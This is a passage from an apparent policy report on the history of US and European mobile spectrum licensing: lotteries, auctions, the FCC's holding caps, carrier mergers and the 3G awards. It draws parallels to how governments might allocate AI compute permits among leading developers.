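One of the largest buyers was McCaw Cellular, a former cable television company. It bought licences across the country and in 1990 took control of LIN Broadcasting, one of the partners in the big-city awards. By 1992 it was among the country's largest cellular carriers. AT&T had invented cellular telephones but lost its cellular business to the Bell companies when the government broke it up in 1984. In 1994 it re-entered the industry by buying McCaw for more than $11 billion, and so acquired licences that the FCC had given away. The Bell companies also bought open licences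 in cities outside their own territories.

Customers wanted telephones that worked when they travelled, so companies tried to combine local licences into national networks, which most other countries had licensed from the start. The FCC noted in 1992 that brokers had probably collected more than $1 billion in fees from the effort to combine the 734 markets into two such networks, at least as much as the applicants had spent on the lotteries.

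Therefore, neither the lottery nor the hearings and partnerships had much effect on who eventually owned the industry. In Kwerel's data on the thirty largest markets, where the FCC held no lotteries, 38 of the 60 licences had changed majority owner at least once by 1998. Without a holding cap, small developers that received tradable chip permits would probably sell many of them to the leaders too. If the regulator banned resale, some permits would stay with developers that could not use them well.

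### What the delay cost

The delay before 1983 cost much more than the lotteries did. A 1991 study by the consultants Rohlfs, Jackson and Kelley put the loss at about $85 billion, assuming the FCC had delayed the service by ten years. Hausman arrived at nearly $100 billion by estimating how much more subscribers would have paid for the service than it cost them.

Hausman collected prices and subscriber numbers from 1989 to 1993 for the thirty largest metropolitan markets, which held 41 percent of the population. He used the price of the cheapest plan for 160 minutes of calls a month. He estimated that a 10 percent rise in price cut the number of subscribers by about 5 percent, an elasticity of 0.51. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the yearly gain to subscribers equals their spending divided by twice the elasticity. Subscribers spent about $24.6 billion a year, so the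 gain was about $24 billion. Hausman treats this as a lower bound. His preferred demand curve gives $49.8 billion, but with a standard error of $22.6 billion, so the true figure could plausibly be a fraction of that or nearly twice as much.

He then asked what subscribers would have gained in 1983 if cellular service had already been running for ten years.

| Assumption about 1983 | Loss to consumers in that year, in 1994 dollars |
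|---|---|
| Same price and demand as in 1994 | $49.8 billion |
| Price 50 percent higher | $33.5 billion |
| Price 50 percent higher, and demand half as great | $16.7 billion |

Ten years is a high estimate of the delay. Japan's first network opened in 1979 and the Nordic countries' in 1981, so an American network in 1973 would have been the world's first, and its telephones would have used primitive, expensive chips. Hausman's most cautious case partly allows for this by halving demand. Even if a faster FCC had saved only three years, that case implies a loss of tens of billions of dollars.

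Hausman's general point still holds that consumers lose more when a new service is banned than when it is overpriced, because they lose everything they would have gained from it rather than just the amount they were overcharged. But the delay came mainly from the argument over which companies to admit. Nobody could apply for a licence until the FCC settled that argument in 1981, so a lottery or an auction would not have helped before then. In AI, a government that could not decide who was eligible for permits might similarly hold up new data centres for years. Every developer would be worse off, although the leaders would still have the chips they already owned.

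### What the two carriers charged

A market split equally between two firms scores 5,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, far above the 1,800 threshold for high concentration. Economists often describe pricing in such markets with a conduct parameter, θ, in the formula (P − c)/P = θ/ε, where P is the price, c the cost of serving one more customer and ε the elasticity of demand. In a competitive market, θ is 0 and price equals cost. If two equal firms independently choose how much to sell, θ is one half, and if they act together as a monopolist, it is 1. With a cost of $50 and an elasticity of 2, the price is $50 in a competitive market, about $67 if the two firms choose independently and $100 if they act as a monopolist.

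The American cellular market suited this kind of test because the FCC had defined each market's boundaries and admitted exactly two firms. In *Collusive Conduct in Duopolies*, Parker and Röller (1994) found that prices were significantly above both the competitive level and the level expected from two non-cooperating firms. In the version published in 1997, they linked the high prices to two features of ownership. Some carriers faced the same rival in many cities, so a price cut in one could bring retaliation in another. In other cases, the two carriers in a city were partners in a company elsewhere.

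Busse (2000), in *Multimarket Contact and Price Coordination in the Cellular Telephone Industry*, studied how the carriers might have coordinated without an illegal agreement. She found a pricing pattern across several cities that raised prices by about 7 to 10 percent, and ruled out a number of explanations that did not involve cooperation. Her estimate covers only the effect of that pattern, and even without it, two carriers would probably have charged more than carriers in a competitive market.

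Jung and Duso (2004), in *Product Market Competition and Lobbying Coordination in the U.S. Mobile Telecommunications Industry*, concluded that the early carriers behaved as if each chose its best response to the other, without cooperating. They also found that state price caps held prices down on average, and that the carriers' campaign contributions made the caps less strict. Hausman's elasticity is also hard to reconcile with full collusion. If a 10 percent price rise loses only 5 percent of subscribers, two firms acting as one would earn more by raising prices further, and the carriers had not done so. But firms in a young industry may hold prices down to attract customers. The studies disagree about whether the carriers cooperated, but even two firms that do not cooperate normally charge more than firms in a competitive market would.

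The GAO was more cautious. It found no evidence of collusion, and the average price of about 150 minutes a month had fallen by about 27 percent after inflation between 1985 and 1991. In about two-thirds of the thirty largest markets, the two carriers' best prices were within 10 percent of each other, but competitive firms also charge similar prices. The GAO could not tell whether prices were competitive because the FCC did not collect data on costs. California regulators, who had some cost data, calculated that the state's carriers earned a return on equity of about 25 percent in 1988 and decided that prices were well above cost. They said they would have licensed more carriers if they had had the power.

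High profits alone do not prove that the carriers were failing to compete, because some of the profit was scarcity rent from the limited spectrum. A ceiling on compute would make AI companies' profits hard to interpret for the same reason, so a regulator who wanted to know whether permits were suppressing competition would have to collect data on costs and prices from the beginning.

The FCC required carriers to sell service wholesale to resellers, who competed for customers. Resellers depended on the two carriers for nearly everything they sold, so they could not undercut the carriers by much. Hausman found in evidence to California regulators that the number of resellers had no significant effect on retail prices. Developers that rent chips from a competitor would be in a similar position.

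### The number of licences and the way they changed hands

Carriers that paid for their licences did not charge more than those that got them free. Kwerel compared prices in the three years before and after each licence's first sale in the thirty largest markets. Prices fell by an average of 12 percent, against 10 percent over matching periods in markets with no sale. Over one year before and after, they fell by 5 percent in markets with a sale and 8 percent in those without. Many of the sales took place in 1995, just before new carriers entered and prices fell everywhere, so small differences mean little. But the result is what economic theory predicts. The money a company paid for its licence is already spent whatever price it charges, so the price depends on demand, current costs and competition.

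The FCC's decision to allow only two carriers in each city therefore mattered more to customers than how it picked them. Whether a carrier got its licence free, won it in a lottery or bought it through a broker, customers had the same two networks to choose from. The method of award decided who received the rent and how much of it was spent on lawyers, engineers and brokers. Hazlett estimates that by 1990 the licences in all markets were worth about $90 billion, and the Treasury had received almost nothing for them. Part of that value came from the rule against a third carrier. *A Welfare Analysis of Spectrum Allocation Policies* (Hazlett and Muñoz, 2006) points out that rules favouring monopoly raise the value of a licence and leave the public worse off. A high price for permits is therefore poor evidence that a policy is good.

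The method of award did have some effect on competition, though. The partnerships that settled the hearings helped to make rivals in one city partners in another. Because the licences covered small local markets, carriers had to build national networks through purchases, so the same few firms competed with each other in cities across the country. If Parker and Röller are right, both the partnerships between rivals and the repeated contact across markets raised prices. The FCC could have avoided some of this by issuing licences for larger areas and limiting joint ownership.

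In 1986 the FCC released the 10 megahertz it had kept in reserve and gave half to each of the two existing carriers, free, instead of trying to make room for a third. The spectrum was probably too little for a strong competitor, and the carriers in the biggest cities did run short of capacity a few years later, but the decision closed off the only room for entry until the mid-1990s. A government that capped compute would face this choice repeatedly, because it would have to raise the cap as chips improved. If it shared out each increase in proportion to existing holdings, the leaders' shares would never fall, however fairly it had awarded the first permits.

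## American spectrum auctions since 1994

The FCC held its first spectrum auction in July 1994. By early 2024 it had held more than 100 and raised more than $200 billion, according to Umair Javed of the wireless industry's trade association, a panelist in the Technology Policy Institute's *30 Years of Auctions* (2024).

Auctions avoid most of the waste that hearings and lotteries caused. Hazlett and Muñoz (2010) add that auctions give licences to the most productive firms at the start, which saves the cost of transferring licences later. This assumes that the highest bidder will make the best use of the licence, but a leading firm may bid high to keep it from a rival. Regulators have tried several safeguards against this, but the number of national mobile networks has fallen from six in 2003 to three.

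### How the auction works

The FCC adopted a new format in 1994, the simultaneous ascending auction, which economists including Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson designed. It sells many licences at once over a series of rounds.

1. Each bidder pays a deposit, which buys bidding units. A licence that covers more people or more bandwidth requires more units, so the deposit limits how much a bidder can pursue in any one round.
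2. The FCC opens all the licences together. In each round, bidders can raise the price of any licence by at least a set amount. The FCC then publishes the bids, but it now keeps the bidders' names secret until the auction ends.
3. An activity rule makes bidders take part from the beginning. According to the FCC, they would otherwise often wait until the last minute. Suppose a bidder has 100 units and must bid on 80 percent of them. If it bids on only 60, its limit drops to 75, because 60 is 80 percent of 75. The requirement rises as the auction goes on. It reached 98 percent in the 2008 auction, with ten 15-minute rounds a day, as RCR Wireless News' *700 MHz auction moves into 'stage three'* (2008) reported.
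4. No licence closes until a round passes without a new bid on any of them.
5. The winners have ten business days to top up their deposits to the required down payment.

Keeping bidding open on every licence lets bidders switch to the cheapest one. Suppose three firms each want one of two identical licences and value it at $12 million, $10 million and $7 million. Whenever one licence becomes more expensive, a bidder switches to the other, so the two prices rise together. At about $7 million the third firm drops out and the auction ends. The winners pay roughly what the strongest loser would have paid, which is less than the licences are worth to them.

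The format is risky for a firm that needs several licences together. A newcomer planning a national network might win licences for half the country, find the rest too expensive, and be left with licences it cannot use profitably. Cramton, Kwerel and colleagues (2011), in *Using Spectrum Auctions to Enhance Competition in Wireless Services*, call this the exposure problem and note that it can stop a firm from bidding at all. An incumbent faces less risk because it can add a single licence to its existing network.

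Bidders also found ways to communicate. In an auction that ended in 1997, some of them used the last digits of their bids to identify a market and warn rivals away from it. The FCC responded by restricting bids to preset amounts, and later by hiding the bidders' names.

### More carriers and lower prices

The first auction of frequencies for mobile telephones ran from December 1994 to March 1995 and raised about $7 billion. It covered part of a new band called PCS (personal communications services), which had 120 megahertz, compared with 50 for cellular. The FCC divided the band into three licences of 30 megahertz and three of 10 in each part of the country. It also capped each firm's holdings at 45 megahertz in any area. A cellular carrier already held 25, so it could not buy a 30-megahertz licence in its own cities.

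The cap kept each city's two cellular carriers from buying the first two new licences there. But established firms still provided much of the new competition, and many of the buyers were cellular carriers from elsewhere. A partnership between Sprint and three cable companies won the most licences. AT&T and a consortium of Bell companies came next, and they used the auction to enter each other's territory.

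By 2002 about four in five Americans lived in a county with at least five carriers, according to the FCC's annual competition report. Carriers' average revenue per minute of calls fell from about 47 cents in 1994 to about 11 cents in 2002. Digital equipment also cut the cost of a call in those years, so competition from new carriers cannot explain the whole decline. But prices had fallen much more slowly in the decade when each city had only two carriers.

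Cramton, Skrzypacz and Wilson (2007), in *The 700 MHz Spectrum Auction*, agree that consumers gained a great deal from the entry that began in 1995. But they note that the average monthly bill, adjusted for inflation, started to rise after 1999. They consider the bill a better measure of competition than the price per minute because most of the cost of serving a customer is fixed. However, customers were also talking for much longer each month, which weakens this argument.

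### Why an incumbent may outbid a newcomer

In 1982 the economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery explained why a monopolist might patent inventions it did not intend to use. The same reasoning applies to licences. Suppose one firm serves a market and earns 100, and the government auctions a second licence. If a newcomer wins it, competition lowers prices and each firm earns 35. The newcomer will therefore pay up to 35. The incumbent earns 100 if it wins and 35 if it loses, so it will pay up to 65. The newcomer drops out at 35, and the incumbent buys the licence for slightly more. Even if the incumbent never uses the licence, it is left with about 65 after paying for it, compared with 35 if the newcomer had won.

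The incumbent wins whenever a monopoly's profit exceeds the combined profit of two competitors, which is 70 here. It usually does, because competition passes part of the profit to customers. Tauman, Weiss and Zhao (2017) describes the same condition for patents, where the monopolist buys the patent and shelves it if that costs less than the profit it would lose to a new competitor.

The Department of Justice (2013) divided what a firm will pay for spectrum into use value, which is what the firm can earn by serving customers with it, and foreclosure value, which is what the firm gains by keeping it from a rival. In the example, the incumbent's 65 is entirely foreclosure value. Auction bids combine the two, although only use value benefits the public.

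Foreclosure value, the gain from keeping a competitor out, grows with the size of the incumbent's business. In the model that Cramton and colleagues use, each licence earns the same amount, which depends on how many firms compete. Suppose each licence earns 40 under a monopoly and 25 when there are two firms. An incumbent with two licences would earn 120 if it won a third and 50 if a newcomer won it, so it would pay up to 70. With four licences, it would pay up to 100. The newcomer would pay up to 25 in both cases. If the government barred the incumbent from bidding, competition among several newcomers would still push the price to 25, so the treasury would lose nothing.

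Incumbents find it harder to block a newcomer when there are several of them. Suppose three firms earn 20 each and would earn 13 each if a fourth entered. Keeping the fourth firm out is worth 7 to each of them and 21 to all three. The newcomer would pay up to 13, so no incumbent would outbid it just to block entry, and each would prefer that another paid. They would have to act together, and antitrust law forbids them to do so by agreement.

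But that assumes the incumbents have no use for the licence. If they do, blocking can happen without any coordination.

| | Licence useful only for blocking | Licence earns as much as an existing one |
|---|---|---|
| Most that one incumbent would pay to stop the newcomer | 7 | 27 |
| Most that the newcomer would pay | 13 | 13 |
| Result | Newcomer wins, unless the incumbents act together | An incumbent wins, at about 20 |

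In the second case, an incumbent that wins earns 20 on each of its two licences, 40 in total, compared with 13 if the newcomer won. The price stops at 20 because the incumbents are also bidding against each other. Between the two cases, an incumbent outbids the newcomer if the licence's use value is more than 6. Large AI developers can nearly always use more chips, so a capped supply of compute permits would probably be closer to the second case.

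In *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, Salant (1982) objected that the theory assumes nobody can resell the patent. Suppose the newcomer in the first example wins the licence and can sell it to the incumbent. A monopoly earns 30 more than two competitors combined, so both firms gain from a sale, and if they split the gain equally the newcomer receives 50. Both firms will now bid up to 50 in the auction, so the incumbent no longer has an advantage. However, the market still ends up as a monopoly whoever wins, unless the antitrust authorities block the sale.

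### The small-business set-aside and NextWave

Congress told the FCC to give small businesses, rural telephone companies and firms owned by women and minorities a chance to win licences. After a 1995 Supreme Court decision on racial preferences, the FCC helped only small businesses. It reserved the third 30-megahertz licence in each area, known as the C block, for firms with less than $125 million in annual revenue and less than $500 million in assets. Winners could pay 10 percent at the start and the rest over ten years.

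These terms encouraged firms to bid too much. Suppose a licence is equally likely to turn out to be worth 100 or 20, for an average of 60. A firm that must pay the full price will bid at most 60. A firm that has put down only 10 percent can go bankrupt if the licence turns out to be worth 20, and lose only its deposit. It breaks even on average at a price of about 91, where it is equally likely to gain 9 or lose 9.

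The auction ended in May 1996 with winning bids of about $10 billion, nearly three times as much per megahertz as the large companies had paid a year earlier. The four largest bidders had made about 75 percent of the bids by value. The top three went bankrupt, and the fourth did not make its down payment.

NextWave, the largest C block bidder, had bid $4.2 billion. It filed for bankruptcy in 1998, and the FCC cancelled its licences and auctioned them again. In 2003 the Supreme Court ruled that the FCC could not cancel a bankrupt firm's licences for failing to pay, so the FCC had to return them. NextWave settled by giving up 75 percent of its licences, and in March 2005 the FCC let it sell the rest to Verizon for $3 billion. By then, most of the C block's 30 megahertz had gone unused for almost ten years. The sale gave one of the country's two largest carriers some of the spectrum that the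 FCC had reserved for small firms.

Much of the damage came from the credit terms, which a government could leave out of a set-aside. But a small firm rarely has the money to build a telephone network, and if larger companies finance it, they may control it. In later auctions the FCC let big carriers back small firms such as Alaska Native Wireless and Salmon PCS, which some people regarded as fronts for the carriers. When the FCC tightened its rules on control, fewer small businesses took part.

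The FCC also offered small firms bidding credits, which are discounts on winning bids. With a 25 percent credit, a newcomer that values a licence at 35 can bid about 47, since it will pay only three-quarters of that. An incumbent willing to pay up to 65 still wins, but pays 47 instead of 35. The newcomer would need a credit of more than 46 percent to win. Small credits can therefore raise revenue without helping newcomers win licences. Cramton and colleagues judged that credits for small businesses had no major effect on competition among American carriers.

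### The holding cap and the mergers after 2003

The holding cap worked better than the set-aside. It applied to purchases of other companies as well as to auctions, so the spectrum in every city had to be split among at least four firms. But the cap could also limit capacity, since a carrier with more spectrum can often serve more customers from the same towers. The Department of Justice noted that doubling a carrier's spectrum can sometimes more than double its capacity, and the large carriers complained that the cap kept them from expanding as traffic grew. The FCC raised the cap to 55 megahertz in 2001 and replaced it with case-by-case review in January 2003.

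Cingular, which belonged to two of the Bell companies, bought AT&T Wireless in October 2004, and in December Sprint agreed to merge with Nextel. The combined Cingular held more than 55 megahertz in many cities, so the old cap would have stopped the purchase or forced Cingular to sell much of its spectrum.

The national market shares in Cramton, Skrzypacz and Wilson allow a rough estimate of how much the mergers raised concentration. In 2003 the six national carriers had 23, 18, 16, 13, 11 and 8 percent of the market, and together they contributed 1,463 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). By 2006 the four remaining carriers contributed 2,174, an increase of 711. Combining two firms raises the index by twice the product of their shares. At 2003 shares, the Cingular merger adds 576 points and the Sprint merger 286, for a total of 862, which is more than the whole increase.

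The FCC's competition reports give higher figures because they average the index across local markets, where a few firms often have large shares.

| End of year | FCC's average HHI for local markets | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 2,151 | Six national carriers, just after the cap ended |
| 2005 | 2,706 | Cingular and Sprint mergers complete |
| 2008 | 2,848 | Verizon about to buy Alltel, a large regional carrier |
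| 2011 | 2,873 | Government blocks AT&T's purchase of T-Mobile |
| 2013 | 3,027 | T-Mobile has bought the discount carrier MetroPCS |
| 2016 | about 3,100 | Four national carriers remain |

### The auction of 2008

The switch to digital television freed frequencies around 700 megahertz. Signals at these low frequencies travel further and pass through walls more easily than PCS signals, so a carrier needs fewer towers. Verizon and AT&T (called Cingular until 2007) already held most of the older cellular spectrum, which has the same advantage. Two months before the auction of these frequencies, Cramton, Skrzypacz and Wilson urged the government to stop the two carriers from buying another national set of low frequencies. They argued that the carriers had reason to buy it even if neither planned to build on it for years.

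The FCC did not exclude Verizon and AT&T from its 2008 auction of 700 MHz spectrum, and they bid $16.3 billion of the $19.6 billion it raised, or 83 percent. Verizon won the licences covering the 48 contiguous states in the largest block for about $4.7 billion. Cramton and colleagues report that it paid substantially less than similar spectrum cost in the other blocks, partly because of the activity rule. Some rivals willing to pay more had been bidding on smaller licences and no longer had enough bidding units to switch. The block's licences also required the winner to let customers use any device or application, which may explain some of the lower price.

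It is hard to tell whether the leaders were trying to keep rivals out. Verizon opened a 4G network on its new block in December 2010, less than three years after the auction, so it clearly wanted to use that spectrum. But it also bought licences in two smaller blocks, left many of them idle, and sold them to AT&T and T-Mobile in 2013 and 2014. An earlier case in New York looks more like an attempt to keep a rival out. When the FCC auctioned NextWave's licences again in January 2001, Verizon won two of the three there and AT&T Wireless won the third, for more than $2 billion each. Both already had spectrum in the city, while Cingular had none and did not win a licence there. However, New York was the most valuable market in the country, and both winners may have needed the capacity.

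Smaller carriers that won licences in 2008 also struggled to get phones that worked on their frequencies. The industry wrote a technical standard for phones that worked on AT&T's frequencies but not on the neighbouring block, where many small carriers had bought licences. The stated reason was interference from a television channel next to that block. Few manufacturers made phones for the block, and it was still mostly unused six years after the auction. AT&T agreed in 2013 to support phones that worked on both sets of frequencies.

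A licence that lasts ten or fifteen years and is almost certain to be renewed makes it cheap to hold spectrum without using it. *Redesigning Spectrum Licenses* (Milgrom, Weyl and Zhang, 2017) proposed an annual fee. Each holder would name a price at which it would sell its licence to anyone, and pay perhaps 10 percent of that price every year. A firm that named a low price would risk losing the licence. To keep it from a rival, the firm would have to name a high price and pay a higher fee, such as $100 million a year on a licence declared at $1 billion. The FCC has not adopted the idea, and it chose renewable ten-year licences for the band the proposal was meant for.

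### The Justice Department's advice of 2013

In 2011 AT&T tried to buy T-Mobile, arguing in part that both were running out of spectrum. The Department of Justice sued, and AT&T gave up in December. Both companies then announced faster networks that would reach more of the country than they had said was possible without the merger, partly by reusing frequencies from older technology. T-Mobile began to attract AT&T's customers with cheaper plans that did not include the cost of a phone.

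In April 2013 the Department advised the FCC on its next large auction, which would sell 600-megahertz television frequencies. Verizon and AT&T held 78 percent of the low-frequency spectrum, and Sprint and T-Mobile had almost none. The Department said that unless there was strong evidence that the leaders were using their spectrum efficiently and still lacked capacity, it would expect smaller rivals to make the best use of new spectrum. It recommended announcing rules before the auction, because reviewing every winning bid afterwards would take too long.

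AT&T's general counsel replied that the advice would "rig" the auction in favour of two companies, according to Next TV's *AT&T Accuses DOJ of Advising FCC to Rig Spectrum Auctions*. The ITIF (2015), a technology policy institute in Washington, accepted that foreclosure was possible in theory but wanted the FCC to examine rigorously how likely it was before acting. Neither the Department's advice nor the New York example showed how much of any bid was foreclosure value, which nobody can observe directly because a bidder names only one price.

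In 2014 the FCC decided to reserve up to 30 megahertz in each area of an upcoming auction for carriers with little low-frequency spectrum. The auction ended in 2017 with bids of $19.8 billion. T-Mobile spent about $8 billion and won 45 percent of the spectrum sold, which gave it low frequencies across the country. Dish, a satellite television company, spent $6.2 billion. AT&T spent less than $1 billion and Verizon bought nothing.

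The reserve helped T-Mobile, but the leaders, AT&T and Verizon, would probably not have blocked it anyway. They could bid freely on the unreserved licences but hardly did. AT&T was about to gain other low frequencies through a government contract to build an emergency services network, and Verizon was more interested in higher frequencies. If keeping spectrum from rivals had been worth a great deal to them, both would have bid more.

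### From four networks to three

T-Mobile and Sprint agreed to merge in 2018. A group of states sued to block the merger, and their expert calculated that it would raise the national HHI by nearly 700 points to almost 3,200. The companies replied that Sprint was too weak to compete for much longer and that their combined spectrum would make a better 5G network. A federal judge ruled for the companies, and the merger closed in April 2020.

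The Department of Justice settled with T-Mobile and Sprint over their merger in 2019 on the condition that Dish become a new fourth carrier. Dish had been buying licences since 2008 but had used few of them. Under the settlement it bought Sprint's prepaid business, Boost, for $1.4 billion, and got the right to use T-Mobile's network for seven years while it built its own. Dish's network reached 70 percent of the population by 2023, as the government required, but Boost's customers fell from about 9 million to about 7 million by the end of 2024. By then EchoStar, a satellite company with the same controlling shareholder, had merged with Dish and taken on its heavy debts.

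In May 2025 the FCC began to investigate whether EchoStar, which owns Dish and Boost Mobile, was using its spectrum as its licences required. In August EchoStar agreed to sell licences to AT&T for about $23 billion. In September and November it agreed to sell others to SpaceX for nearly $20 billion, mostly for connecting phones directly to satellites. Under the AT&T deal, Boost keeps its customers but relies on AT&T's network. The deal includes the 600-megahertz spectrum that Dish won in 2017 and spectrum from an auction that ended in early 2022, in which the FCC limited each bidder to 40 megahertz. AT&T bought its full 40 in that auction, and three years later it agreed to buy Dish's 30 as well. The limit affected who won the spectrum at auction but did little to keep it with separate companies afterwards.

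T-Mobile also bought most of the regional carrier UScellular in 2025. When the Department of Justice let the purchase proceed, it noted that the three national carriers had more than 90 percent of mobile subscriptions and more than 80 percent of the spectrum. SpaceX might eventually become a fourth competitor, but satellites have far less capacity in cities than tower networks do.

Recent auctions have mostly favoured the same three companies. The largest in the FCC's history, which ended in 2021, raised $81 billion, and Verizon, AT&T and T-Mobile bid about 96 percent of it. In 2022 the FCC sold leftover licences in a band where T-Mobile already had most of the spectrum. RCR Wireless News' *Auction moves to four daily rounds* gave T-Mobile's existing position as one likely reason for the slow bidding. T-Mobile won about 7,200 of the 7,900 licences sold, for $304 million. Few other firms could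 make much use of scattered pieces of a band that T-Mobile dominated, so T-Mobile did not need to outbid them to keep them out.

The FCC's authority to hold auctions lapsed in March 2023. Congress restored it in July 2025 through the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which also requires the government to make at least 800 megahertz available for auction, as CSIS's *Why the Administration Needs to Deliver on Spectrum* explains. The FCC scheduled its next sale, Auction 113, for June 2026. The auction offered about 200 licences left over from one that ended in 2015. Firms backed by Dish had won most of them, then failed to pay after the FCC refused them small-business credits.

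### How much the auctions caused

Using auctions rather than lotteries probably had little effect on how many carriers entered the market in the 1990s. The FCC more than tripled the spectrum available for mobile phones, from 50 to 170 megahertz, and its cap kept the existing carriers from buying most of the new licences. A lottery under the same cap would also have produced more carriers. Cramton and colleagues likewise conclude that the amount of spectrum matters more to competition than auction rules do. The auction was much quicker, however. The FCC finished selling the first PCS licences in just over three months, whereas the cellular lotteries had gone on for five years.

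Auctions did not cause most of the later concentration either. The HHI rose sharply when carriers merged, but it hardly changed between 2008 and 2011, although the two leaders had won most of the 2008 auction. The leaders also bought a great deal of spectrum outside auctions. *The Invisible Infrastructure* (Westling, 2026) notes that national carriers have built up large blocks by buying licences from regional operators and cable companies. Westling regards these sales as moving spectrum to firms that use it more intensively. That is often true, but the sales also remove the firms most likely to grow into competitors.

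Economies of scale explain part of the consolidation. A national network has large fixed costs and spares its customers expensive roaming charges, so regional carriers had good reasons to merge. It is less clear that the country could support only three networks. AT&T's claim in 2011 that it needed T-Mobile's spectrum proved wrong, and T-Mobile became a stronger competitor on its own. The Department of Justice also found that the benefits of extra spectrum shrink as a carrier's holdings grow, and that new equipment can combine small, scattered blocks to work almost as well as one large one.

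Dish's failure is better evidence that scale matters. It owned plenty of spectrum but could not attract enough customers to pay for a network, because it started decades after its rivals with a shrinking prepaid brand and heavy debt. Blocking a merger did more than Dish's licences to maintain four national carriers. After the government stopped AT&T from buying T-Mobile in 2011, the country kept four established national networks for more than eight years.

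## Europe's third-generation mobile licences: hearings and auctions side by side

In 2000 and 2001, most western European governments licensed third-generation (3G) mobile telephony, which was to bring the internet to phones. The awards came close together because the European Union wanted its members ready for launch by January 2002. The frequencies and technology were much the same everywhere, and many of the same companies applied, but some governments held auctions and others held comparative hearings, which Europeans call beauty contests. The United States mostly used one method at a time, so the European awards are the closest thing to a controlled comparison of the two methods.

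The main flaw in the comparison is that governments sold their licences at different times. Investors were very optimistic about 3G in the spring of 2000 and had largely given up on it by 2001. *How (Not) to Run Auctions* (Klemperer, 2001) notes that European telecom shares fell by more than a third between the British auction in April 2000 and the Swiss one at the end of that year. The money a government raised therefore depended partly on when it held its sale.

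| | Britain | Netherlands | Germany | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Auction | Auction | Auction | Beauty contest |
| Date of award | April 2000 | July 2000 | August 2000 | December 2000 |
| Existing operators | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Licences | 5 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Bidders or applicants | 13 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| Total price | €38.3 billion | €2.7 billion | €50.8 billion | Small fees only |
| Price per inhabitant | €650 | €170 | €615 | Almost nothing |
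| Newcomers that won | TIW | None | MobilCom, Group 3G | HI3G, Orange |

The British and Dutch totals come from the United Nations' telecommunications agency, the ITU, and the auction prices per inhabitant from Klemperer.

### Britain's reserved licence

Britain at first expected to sell only four licences, the same as its number of existing operators. The government's advisers, including Klemperer, feared that newcomers would not bother to bid. The incumbents already had customers and masts, so a licence was worth more to them, and in an ascending auction they could always raise their bids. The advisers designed a hybrid auction in which prices would rise until five firms remained, and each of the five would then make one sealed bid for the four licences. This would have given a newcomer that reached the last stage some chance of winning.

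When a fifth licence became available, the government dropped the sealed bids and reserved one licence for a newcomer. No firm could win more than one licence. Nine newcomers entered. *The Biggest Auction Ever* (Binmore and Klemperer, 2001) reports that the sale raised £22.5 billion, about 2.5 percent of national income.

TIW, a Canadian company, won the reserved licence for about £4.4 billion. Hutchison Whampoa, a Hong Kong conglomerate, had backed the bid and took over the licence. Vodafone paid about £6 billion for the only other large licence, which came with slightly less spectrum. The difference is a rough measure of how much more an incumbent would pay than the strongest newcomers, either because it could use the licence better or because it wanted to keep a rival out. The reservation made one licence cheaper, but it probably raised total revenue, because the newcomers it attracted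 also bid for the other four.

### Why newcomers avoided the Dutch auction

Three months later the Netherlands copied the British rules, but it had five incumbents and five licences and reserved none for newcomers. Suppose an incumbent values a licence at 100, a newcomer values it at 80, and preparing a bid costs 2. In an ascending auction the incumbent will outbid the newcomer at any price up to 100, so the newcomer saves its 2 by not entering. In a sealed-bid auction the incumbent has to bid without knowing what the newcomer will offer. If it bids only 70, the newcomer can win with 71, so entering may be worthwhile, and the incumbent has to bid higher in case a newcomer does enter.

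The strongest potential newcomers, Deutsche Telekom, Hutchison and the Japanese operator DoCoMo, formed partnerships with Dutch incumbents instead of bidding against them, and the competition authorities allowed this. The only newcomer to bid alone was a small company, Versatel. The incumbent Telfort threatened in a letter to sue Versatel for damages if it kept bidding, and Versatel stopped. The government had expected almost €10 billion and got less than €3 billion. Klemperer had predicted that few newcomers would come.

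Denmark and Hong Kong each planned to sell four licences in the autumn of 2001, and both had strong incumbents. Denmark chose sealed bids and kept the number of bidders secret. A newcomer, Hutchison's Danish company, beat one of the four incumbents, and the price of €95 per inhabitant was almost double what most analysts expected. Hong Kong had planned a similar design, but its incumbents lobbied for an ordinary ascending auction, and only four bidders entered for the four licences.

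Klemperer was judging a design he had helped to create, and he focused on revenue because it differed so much between countries. He could not assess whether the licences had gone to the firms that valued them most. The Dutch auction raised disappointing revenue, but it left the country with the same five operators as before. His account of entry is still convincing, because the number of bidders changed with the rules as he predicted. A government that offered five compute permits in a field with five leading developers would put newcomers in Versatel's position, unless it reserved a permit for one of them or used sealed bids.

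### Germany lets the bidders decide how many

Börgers and Dustmann (2003), in *Awarding telecom licences*, separate two decisions that every government had to make. The first was how many licences to issue and how much spectrum each should carry, and the second was which companies would get them and at what price. Governments can leave either decision to officials or to a market. Britain fixed the number and auctioned the licences, while Sweden left both decisions to officials.

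Germany used its auction to decide both the number of licences and who won them. It sold twelve blocks of spectrum, and a firm needed two or three blocks for a licence, so the auction could have four to six winners. The advantage was that the firms knew more than the government about how much spectrum a network needed. But customers don't bid, and Jehiel and Moldovanu point out in *The European UMTS/IMT-2000 Licence Auctions* that the number of competitors affects them, so the seller has to correct for the advantage of incumbents.

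Deutsche Telekom and Vodafone's German company, Mannesmann, each had about 40 percent of the German market. They could have settled immediately for two blocks each and saved a great deal of money, or kept bidding for three each until a weaker firm dropped out, which would have left a concentrated industry. After the seventh bidder, Debitel, gave up, the six remaining firms could have shared the twelve blocks equally. Deutsche Telekom kept raising the price for a while, then stopped without driving anyone out, and each firm got two blocks.

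Ewerhart and Moldovanu (2002) argue in *The German UMTS Design* that the firms paid almost €20 billion for nothing because of the exposure problem, which also made American auctions risky for newcomers. Klemperer thinks Deutsche Telekom played badly, since it learnt from the later rounds only that no other firm was leaving. Either way, Germany got six competitors partly by luck. Austria copied the design in November. Six firms entered, took two blocks each almost immediately, and paid €100 per inhabitant.

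Selling compute permits in small units would let the bidding determine the number of frontier developers, as it determined the number of mobile operators in Germany's auction. Deutsche Telekom and Vodafone decided that buying enough spectrum to shut out their rivals was not worth the price, but the leading AI developers might decide that buying enough permits to do so was.

### Sweden's contest and Telia's defeat

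Sweden could not easily have held an auction because, according to Ericsson's company history *Historic highs*, Swedish law did not allow licence fees to exceed the regulator's administrative costs. The regulator, PTS, also wanted 3G built quickly and everywhere, so it decided to reward promises of coverage.

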